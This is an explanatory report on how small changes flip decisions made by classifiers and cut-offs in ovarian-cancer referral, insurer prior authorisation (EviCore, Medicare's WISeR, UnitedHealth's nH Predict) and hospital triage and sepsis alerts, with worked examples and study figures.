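# Brittleness of learned classifiers at decision cut-offs in medical-necessity and triage decisions

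## How a score becomes a medical decision, and when that decision is brittle

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use software to sort patients and requests for care. Much of this software relies on a classifier, a model fitted to past cases that assigns a new case to a category such as "refer" or "do not refer". Most classifiers first give the case a numerical score, which users often read as a probability. The software then compares the score with a cut-off (often called a "threshold"), the score at which the decision changes. Two patients whose scores differ by a thousandth can therefore receive different care. A flip is a change of decision for the same case when nothing relevant to the right decision has changed. Brittleness is the tendency of decisions to flip under small changes, such as a rounded measurement, a reworded note or a retrained model.

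### One patient, from record to action

Mrs Berg, an invented patient, is 58, and an ultrasound scan has found a tumour on one of her ovaries. Her record holds the six facts that *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses to predict ovarian cancer: her age, the largest diameter of the tumour (62 mm), the share of it that is solid tissue, the blood level of the tumour marker CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the scan shows small projections with blood flow. A classifier combines these into a score of 0.104. Her clinic uses a cut-off of 0.10, so it refers her to a cancer centre. If x is a patient's record, f(x) the score and t the cut-off, the clinic refers the patient if f(x) ≥ t and not otherwise.

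Choosing a cut-off such as 0.10 is a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Using a cut-off of 0.10 means accepting that up to nine women will have extensive surgery for a benign tumour for every woman who has it for a cancer. In general, a cut-off of t means accepting a ratio of true to false alarms as low as t/(1−t). Clinicians from different countries named cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.40. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) lets the best cut-off vary with the patient's welfare, whereas the usual classifier applies one value to everybody.

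Mrs Berg meets a second cut-off when her insurer reviews her planned operation in advance, a step called prior authorisation. The insurer applies the test of medical necessity, which a payer (a private insurer or a public programme) uses to decide whether it covers this care for this patient. Definitions differ between contracts and countries, but they usually require that the care suits the diagnosis, follows accepted practice and goes no further than the patient needs. A classifier might score how closely her request resembles requests that reviewers approved in the past. The insurer would then approve a high-scoring request at once and send a lower-scoring one to a human reviewer. This classifier predicts a reviewer's judgement, whereas the clinic's classifier predicts a fact that the pathologist will establish after surgery.

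The cancer centre cannot see every referred woman on the same day, so it triages them, sorting them by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments often triage patients on fixed scales such as the five-level Emergency Severity Index. The study *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* draws on 39,375 cases from a Greek university hospital, where 25 emergency physicians assigned these levels and consulted a senior colleague when unsure. Five levels have four boundaries, and a small change can move a patient across any of them. Assigning less urgency than the case needs is called under-triage, and assigning more is called over-triage.

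### Scores against outcomes

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 0.10 cut-off the counts were these:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.10 or higher | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 0.10 | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who score at or above the cut-off, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without it who score below, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all patients on the correct side of the cut-off, here 710 of 894, or 79%. A higher cut-off would have spared some women with benign tumours the larger operation but missed more cancers.

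The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX gave the malignant tumour the higher score in about 91% of them, an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman's score could then reach the cut-off.

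Checking calibration reveals that error by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Of the women who score 0.10, for example, about one in ten should have cancer. ADNEX underestimated the risk overall, with 23% more cancers in the group than its scores added up to.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the AUROC deserves. Van Calster and colleagues count it among the essential measures to report, while *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* contends that no known use of the ROC curve coherently informs a clinical decision. Either way, anyone judging a deployed system needs to examine what happens at the cut-off separately, because even Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model useful.

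### Equal averages, different patients

Even AUROC and accuracy together leave individual decisions open. Here are two invented models scoring the same eight women, again with a cut-off of 0.10:

| Patient | Tumour | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.60, refer | 0.60, refer |
| B | malignant | 0.30, refer | 0.30, refer |
| C | malignant | 0.12, refer | 0.08, do not refer |
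| D | malignant | 0.08, do not refer | 0.12, refer |
| E | benign | 0.11, refer | 0.07, do not refer |
| F | benign | 0.07, do not refer | 0.11, refer |
| G | benign | 0.04, do not refer | 0.04, do not refer |
| H | benign | 0.02, do not refer | 0.02, do not refer |

Each model refers three of the four women with cancer and one of the four without, so both have an accuracy of 75%. Both also score the malignant tumour higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Their scores add up to the same total. Yet the models disagree about C, D, E and F, so replacing one with the other would change the decision for half of the clinic's patients without changing the validation report.

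That example was constructed to be extreme, but Barreñada and colleagues found the same thing on a realistic scale. They trained 59,400 models and applied them all to the same 100 real patients. When only the random sample of 400 training patients varied, on average 6% of the models placed a given patient on the opposite side of a 0.10 cut-off from the majority. With 10,000 training patients, the figure dropped to 1%. When they also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data, the figure was 12% with 400 training patients and still 11% with 10,000, although the mean AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. More data of the same kind therefore reduces only the disagreement that comes from sampling. However, the large training sets were synthetic, generated from about a thousand real records, and some of the disagreement reflects real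 differences between hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Ordinary logistic regression (a weighted sum of the predictors, converted to a probability) and a small neural network both had an AUROC of 0.84. At a cut-off of 0.02, the regression had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 31%, while the network had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75%. About 5% of the patients the network placed below 0.02 did have a clot, so the paper's description of both models as well calibrated is hard to accept for the network at low probabilities. Miscalibration, which AUROC does not measure, therefore probably explains part of the difference between the models at this cut-off.

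A patient's score can change a lot without changing the decision, as long as it stays on the same side of the cut-off. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, many models tuned in different ways gave individual patients very different probabilities, but their classifications generally agreed for more than 70% of patients. The models could still disagree on as many as 30% of patients, which is a large share.

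### Four sources of a flip

A small change in the input can change the decision. A second sonographer measures Mrs Berg's tumour as 60 mm instead of 62. Her score drops from 0.104 to 0.098, and the clinic does not refer her. The tumour is the same, and two careful people could easily differ by two millimetres. Differences in codes, missing values or the wording of a note can have the same effect.

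Refitting a model can change the decision a patient receives. Vendors retrain their models on newer data, and many training methods involve chance. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) found that neural networks gave the same patient different risk estimates when only the random elements of training changed. The decisions that changed were concentrated near the cut-off.

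A decision can change because someone moved the cut-off while the score stayed the same. This can happen even if no one has changed their mind about the harms. Van Calster and colleagues took a missed cancer to be nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, which by decision theory gives a cut-off of 0.10. When they instead searched their data for the cut-off with the least total harm, using the same weights, they got 0.06, probably because ADNEX scores ran too low in this group. A woman with a score of 0.08 would get opposite answers under the two cut-offs, although both are based on the same weights. A changed answer counts as a flip only if the right decision has stayed the same, as it does when the cut-off moves because an insurer is short of reviewers. It is not a flip if the cut-off moves because new evidence shows that the surgery is more dangerous than doctors believed,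 since that changes the right decision.

A hospital can have a large language model, a program trained to continue text, read a note and answer with a level of urgency, often without a visible score. Running the model again on the same note can produce a different answer, because it computes a probability for each possible next word and the software usually draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software take the most probable word every time, but the answers often still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests in batches with other users' requests, and a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, and with it the rounding, which shifts the probabilities very slightly. When two words are nearly tied, that shift can change which one the software picks.

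The effect is large enough to see in triage. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, submitted 50 short case descriptions to six chat models three times each, always in a new conversation. Two urologists sorted the answers into emergency care, a routine outpatient visit or observation at home. The least consistent model gave three answers in the same category for 78% of the cases, and the most consistent did so for 96%. The more common error was confusing an outpatient visit with observation at home, but for three of the 25 true emergencies, at least one of Claude Opus 4.8's three answers recommended less than emergency care. The models ran in Chinese on their websites' default settings, so a hospital that controls the settings might do better.

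In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three other chat models answered 150 respiratory questions twice, and 1.3% to 5.3% of the answer pairs had major triage inconsistencies. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because three runs offer more chances to disagree than two and the respiratory figures leave out minor differences. A flip rate, the share of cases or repeated comparisons in which the decision changes, means little unless the tester also states what changed between runs and how many times the test ran.

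### Uncertainty, bias and justified change

Some patients are borderline. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 0.051. Averaging over the plausible risks, to account for uncertainty in the equation, gives 0.047. Only the first figure favours a biopsy, but Riley and colleagues prefer the second as more accurate. An honest doctor would tell him that the decision is close, and might look for more information first.

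Uncertainty of this sort concerns what anyone can know about the patient, whereas brittleness is a property of the decision procedure. A rule that always computes the risk in the same way will give this man the same answer every time, however uncertain his case. The two overlap because the spread of risks that a statistician reports as uncertainty about the model also changes decisions when someone refits the model. But more stable software would not remove the chance in the disease itself, since one of two women with identical records may have cancer and the other not.

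A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so low brittleness is worth having only in a system that someone has also checked against outcomes. The ADNEX scores in the group of 894 women were too low on average, and running the same model again would produce the same low scores. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between inconsistency and error in individual medical images. For each combination of dataset and model design, the researchers trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. On some other images the networks agreed but were wrong, which the researchers interpret as a bias common to all of them. A test for flips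 would not detect those errors. It would also pass a rule that sends everyone to the emergency department, which would never flip and would miss no emergency among the cases of Cai and colleagues, but would be wrong on half of them.

Some changes of decision are correct. Suppose a repeat scan shows that Mrs Berg's tumour has shrunk to 20 mm and has no solid tissue left. Her score falls to 0.02 and the clinic cancels the referral. The result is the same as when the second sonographer read 60 mm, but this time the decision should change, and it would be worrying if the classifier didn't react. One way to tell the cases apart is to show both versions of the record, without the scores, to an experienced clinician and ask whether the patient should be treated differently. The answer is obvious for many changes, but for others it depends on the size of the change. A CA125 level that goes from 38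 to 36 is laboratory noise, while one that goes from 38 to 190 is clinically important, and the tester has to draw a line somewhere between them. It is best to draw it before the test, because afterwards a vendor can explain away any unwelcome change of decision as a response to new clinical information.

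## Where the cut-offs lie in medical-necessity review

So far, Mrs Berg's request for her insurer to approve her operation has gone through one classifier with one cut-off. A real request passes through several points where a small difference can change what happens next, and some of those points involve no model. In 2024, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), insurers made nearly 53 million prior-authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme for older and disabled Americans, and denied about 7.7% of the requests. Finding the points where a small difference matters is the first step in working out how many of those decisions could have gone the other way for a trivial reason.

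### Drawing the path of a request

The simplest way to find the cut-offs is to diagram the path of one kind of request at one payer, from the form that the doctor's office fills in to payment or a denial that nobody contests. Each box is a stage the request can reach, and each arrow leads to a possible next stage. The label on each arrow gives the rule that sends a request that way, the person or program that applies the rule, and any number the rule contains, with the date that number last changed. The payer's counts of how many requests took each arrow last month can then be used to check the diagram. Apart from requests still waiting, the numbers leaving a box should add up to the number entering it. If they don't, the diagram lacks an arrow, perhaps for requests that lapse because the doctor's office did not answer a question in time.

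For Mrs Berg's request the result might look like this:

| Point on the path | What sets the route | A small difference that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for review | The procedure code, and whether her surgeon has an exemption | A neighbouring code for nearly the same operation |
| Automatic approval | The score against the cut-off, or a checklist with every item met | A tumour of 60 mm instead of 62, or a new version of the model |
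| Request for more documents | Whether software or a clerk finds each required document | A scan report filed under another name |
| Nurse's review | Whether the nurse can match the record to the guideline | "Solid areas" in the note where the guideline has "solid components" |
| Doctor's review | The doctor's judgement of medical necessity | Which doctor opens the file |
| Appeal or new request | Whether anyone contests the denial in time, and with what | One more sentence in the surgeon's letter |

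On this path only the doctor can deny the request on medical grounds. At the other points a small difference changes the route, and it changes the decision only if a later step also goes against the patient. The probability of a denial is therefore the probability that the request reaches a reviewer multiplied by the probability that the reviewer refuses it. If a reworded note raises the probability of reaching a reviewer from 10% to 30%, and reviewers refuse 20% of the requests they see, denials rise from 2% to 6%. A tester who records only the final decision would find the four additional denials per hundred requests but miss the sixteen additional patients whose approval was delayed. Recording the route and the decision separately would capture both effects, and it would be clearer to use the word "flip" only for a changed decision.

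Some cut-offs are set by office equipment or the request form. Carelon, a company that reviews requests for insurers, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit that alleged, among other things, that it had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault. If the claim was true, a request could be denied because it was one page over the limit. On the form, the box marked "urgent" can change the deadline, since federal rules now give many plans 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days for a standard one.

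### EviCore's adjustable cut-off

The Carelon case comes from an investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum that focused mainly on a larger company, EviCore. The insurer Cigna owns EviCore, which reviews requests for more than 100 insurers whose plans cover about 100 million people. An algorithm first screens each request using data the doctor's office entered. It can approve the request immediately but cannot deny it. If it finds a problem, the request goes to nurses and doctors who consult the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

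Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore can adjust how many requests its algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", sends to review. They said the algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, for example 75% or 95%. The company can send every request below 95% to review if it wants more denials, or only those below 75% if it wants fewer. The same request, scored at 85%, would be approved immediately at the lower cut-off and reviewed at the higher one.

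A hypothetical payer receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 2,000 score between 0.75 and 0.95, with an average of 0.87. Raising the cut-off for automatic approval from 0.75 to 0.95 would send those 2,000 to reviewers. If the scores are well calibrated, the reviewers would refuse about 13% of them, adding about 260 denials a month. The other 1,740 requests would still be approved, but after a wait.

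Whether those 260 denials count as flips depends on why the cut-off moved. At a cut-off of 0.75, the payer automatically approves some requests with a one-in-four chance of being refused by a reviewer. At 0.95, that chance is at most one in twenty. Raising the cut-off would be sensible if an audit had found that many automatic approvals were for unsuitable operations. But the former employees said that EviCore adjusted the algorithm, sometimes without its clients' knowledge, when it was not saving them enough money to prove its value, and loosened the setting when doctors or employers complained about refusals. Neither reason affects whether a particular patient needs a heart scan, so a decision that changed for either reason was a flip.

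The setting may also have differed between insurers. A former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had both asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Aetna did not directly address a question about such plans but said it never automates medical-necessity denials. Cigna did not answer the question. If the former employee is right, two patients could have identical records and only one have their case sent to review, because their insurers' contracts differ.

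A Cigna spokesperson, speaking for EviCore, said that the company used algorithms in some clinical programmes, and only to speed up approval of appropriate care and reduce doctors' paperwork. EviCore also said that it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines, that it interprets them the same way for every client, and that its algorithm developers work separately from its reviewers. These statements are compatible with the former employees' account, because reviewers can apply the guidelines consistently while someone else changes how many requests reach them. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard, though he doubted that a company paid to reduce spending would review requests objectively.

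Almost all the former employees spoke anonymously, and the investigation does not include a log of the settings. Five people described the same mechanism, which is good evidence that the cut-off was adjustable but weaker evidence of how often and how far EviCore moved it. In a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, the company's denial rate for cardiac imaging ranged from almost 15% in one quarter to 6.1% in another. A moved cut-off, a new guideline or a different mix of requests could each produce that change. A dated list of every cut-off the payer has used would help separate these explanations, so a tester should ask for one early.

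The human review that follows also varies. Gail Miller, a doctor who left EviCore after nine months, said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour and that she often judged requests outside her speciality. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about a heart catheterisation that EviCore had twice refused to a 61-year-old man in Ohio. Three considered it appropriate, and one would have started with a stress test. When experts disagree like this, the outcome of a review depends partly on the reviewer, so the cut-off that sends a request to review matters even though it doesn't deny any requests itself.

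### Six criteria, each read correctly 97% of the time

Many guidelines work as checklists, without a score. Suppose Mrs Berg's insurer approves her operation automatically if her record meets all six of its criteria: a recent scan, a tumour above a certain size, a CA125 result, a note on her general fitness, a specialist's recommendation and a statement that watchful waiting is unsuitable. Software reads the record and marks each criterion as met or not met.

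Mrs Berg meets them all, and the software reads any one criterion correctly 97% of the time. If errors on different criteria are independent, the probability that it reads all six correctly is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.97⁶, which is 0.83. So 83% of eligible requests pass and 17% fail because of a reading error. A vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97% for this software. The share of eligible requests that fail rises quickly with the length of the list:

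| Number of criteria | 95% read correctly | 97% read correctly | 99% read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| 12 | 46% | 31% | 11% |

The 17% figure assumes that errors on different criteria are independent, which is a simplification. One badly scanned page may cause errors on several criteria, which would concentrate the errors in fewer requests. The share of requests that fail could range from 3%, if all the errors fell on the same requests, to 18%, if no two did. Since 17% is close to the upper end, the real figure may well be lower.

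The errors also fall mostly on eligible requests. A request that misses one of the six criteria passes only if the software wrongly marks that criterion as met and reads the other five correctly. At the same error rate, the probability of this is 0.03 × 0.97⁵, or 2.6%. The software is equally likely to err in either direction on any single criterion, but because a request must meet all six, it stops 17% of eligible requests. A payer that checks only for improper approvals would conclude that the software works very well.

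The result of a flip test depends on whether errors vary between runs. A language model may misread different criteria each time it processes the same note. If its errors are independent across runs, two runs on one eligible request will disagree 28% of the time (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). Software with fixed rules will give the same wrong answer every time, so the test will reveal the problem only if the note is reworded.

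A person should review any request that fails the checklist. If nurses catch nine out of ten reading errors, fewer than 2% of eligible requests will still be wrongly stopped. But nurses who see only a list of "unmet" criteria will probably catch fewer errors than nurses who open the record, because people tend to defer to what a computer shows them. The 97% is an assumption, so a tester has to measure the actual figure for each criterion on the payer's own documents, as well as how many errors the reviewers correct.

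### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Doctors in a new US government programme have reported denials that look like misread criteria. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, describes a patient whose record stated four times that there was no numbness. The denial cited numbness, which the reviewer interpreted as ruling out the spinal procedure. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and received a denial about mid-back procedures. The first mistake could come from software that picked out the word "numbness" and missed the "no", or from a hurried person. The doctors suspect artificial intelligence. Jeremy Friese, who runs the company that reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of the software inventing or garbling information.

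The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to continue it through 2031. It applies to 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance, and CMS had reason to think it was paying for some poor care. According to AcademyHealth, its annual spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024.

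Six technology companies, one in each state, assess the requests. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. A diagram of the review process needs to show both routes, because the same case may reach the reviewer with different documents depending on the route.

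The software may approve a request, but under CMS's rules a human clinician must review every denial. Virtix Health, the company for Washington, told Jessica Fu of the Seattle Times that it uses AI only to approve requests and that a board-certified physician is involved in every refusal (*New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain*). Friese said that Humata Health, his company in Oklahoma, gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases in which the clinical data supports approval, so by his account the other 12% of those cases are not approved at once. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports an estimate by federal and company officials that 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. The two figures cannot be compared, because only the Texas figure includes requests that lack clinical support.

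The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company receives nothing for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce its pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme. This payment arrangement gives companies a financial reason to approve fewer requests automatically, but the evidence so far does not establish that any company set a cut-off for that reason.

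EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and by early November it had received about 1,800. In the first three months, two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Approving every request in effect sets the cut-off at zero, so if Innovaccer did as it said, a patient in Ohio could have had a request approved one month and an identical one refused some months later, only because the software could by then detect problems.

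CMS wrote to four of the six companies about other problems. Hanson reports that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days, although the company, Genzeon, was supposed to decide within three. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona by late February. Innovaccer missed two deadlines for opening its online portal. CMS told Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete and that its pattern of denials raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined a month after the others, called its problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review. Virtix told the Seattle Times that it had received far more requests than it expected. CMS says it monitors response times and can demand corrective action, and that the programme aims to reduce inappropriate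 care without delaying appropriate care.

The best measurement of WISeR's effect so far comes from a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Beyond any change elsewhere, spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% from their earlier level and the other WISeR services fell 19.5% (HealthDay, 2026). Services that needed no approval did not change significantly (TechTarget, *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*), so the new requirement probably caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell from the study whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

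These numbers also do not measure flips, because a perfectly consistent rule could deny 20,000 requests and an arbitrary one could deny very few. Late letters, an unfinished portal and too few staff for the number of requests explain part of what patients went through, such as waiting 23 days for a letter. According to AcademyHealth, prior authorisation reduces care most through requests that doctors never submit because they expect a refusal or cannot face the paperwork. A flip test on submitted requests cannot detect these missing requests.

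To measure flips in decisions, one would submit the same request twice, either unchanged or with the note reworded the second time, and compare the answers. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or hallucination. EFF's list of the records released so far includes contracts, an audit guide, weekly status reports, complaints from doctors and the companies' applications, but no results from such tests.

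As of 10 November 2026, WISeR was still running. In July the Senate had voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that kept the programme going expires on 11 December. CMS plans to add services and to exempt doctors who comply well (a "gold card"). The exemption would add another cut-off, based on the doctor's record. Such cut-offs can be hard to meet. After three years of a similar state law in Texas, only 3% of providers had qualified.

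### nH Predict, a forecast of days in a nursing home

A payer can also use a model's prediction without comparing it with a fixed cut-off. The best-known example is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off coverage, although its insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

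Gene Lokken, the first person named in the lawsuit, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* recounts that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also explains that the "90% error rate" many reports attach to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which says that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures are little evidence about the other 99,800 denials and don't directly measure how well the tool predicts days of care.

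UnitedHealth Group gives its account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to estimate a patient's length of stay, likely progress and need for help at home. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, use it to plan the discharge and help set the dates when they review whether the patient still needs the facility. Coordinators may extend a stay but not deny one. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, UnitedHealth maintains, do not rely on nH Predict.

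Even on this account, the prediction affects when a review takes place, and the two sides disagree about whether it also affects the outcome. In the most specific claim, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A target applied to each patient would leave almost no room for clinical judgement, while one applied to the average of a coordinator's patients would still constrain total days but allow one patient to stay longer if another left early.

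No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did what the families allege. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, expressly postpones the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians, how the company oversees it, and how the company evaluates and pays the staff concerned. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, the increase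 can't be attributed to the tool's predictions alone.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because Elkins extended the deadline for the families' experts and told both sides to propose further changes, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) recorded on 1 September. She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence. *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) identifies it as the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

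For a tester, a target differs from a hard cut-off, where a small change matters only for patients close to it, such as Mrs Berg. Mr Dahl, another invented patient, is recovering from a broken hip. If one therapist records that he can walk 15 metres with help and another records 20, a model predicts a stay of 18 days from the first record and 16 from the second. The review moves from day 17 to day 15. If a physician then decides by whether he still needs daily therapy, and he does, he stays in either case and the changed prediction adds only some paperwork. If the staff treat the prediction as the day by which he should leave, he loses two days of care. Used that way, a small change in the prediction can affect almost every patient a little, not only those near a boundary.

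The flip rate is a poor measure here, since most changes would alter the length of the stay without reversing a yes-or-no decision. A better test is to make small changes to the record, report how many days the prediction moves, and then check in past cases how closely the end of coverage followed the prediction among patients with similar needs. If coverage ended on the predicted day far more often than recovery alone would explain, the prediction was being used as a target, whatever the written policy said. The lawsuit may produce evidence on how closely coverage followed the prediction, but probably less on how much small changes move it, because Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code.

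## Where the cut-offs lie in triage and prioritisation

Hospitals also use software to decide whom to treat first, and its cut-offs take several forms. A sepsis alarm compares each patient's score with one fixed number. Emergency triage has a cut-off between each level of urgency and the next. A programme with limited places accepts patients from the top of a ranked list until it is full. A test that finds flipped decisions in an alarm can miss many of them in a ranked list, because a patient's place in the list also depends on other people's scores.

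### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. The medical-records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score reaches a cut-off that the hospital chooses.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the original model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, and its AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the sensitivity as 33% and the specificity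 as 83%. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Tests elsewhere gave only slightly better results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the available studies, and TechTarget gives the pooled AUROC as 0.65.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings, objecting that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The first objection is weak, because the model already missed 67% of cases and a higher cut-off would have missed more. The second is stronger, since a later version that hospitals can tune to their own patients has done better.

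Epic released that version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with both versions scoring the same patients. The AUROC of the revised model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and that of the original from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

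| Health system | Cut-off that catches 60% | Patients without sepsis who reach it | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Median number of scores per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 93 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 83 |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 11 |

A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. The score is not a probability, and each site had fitted the model to its own past patients, so 25 does not mean the same risk at every site. However, Epic recommends 25 as the cut-off for a first evaluation. It would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, but with more false alerts at Emory.

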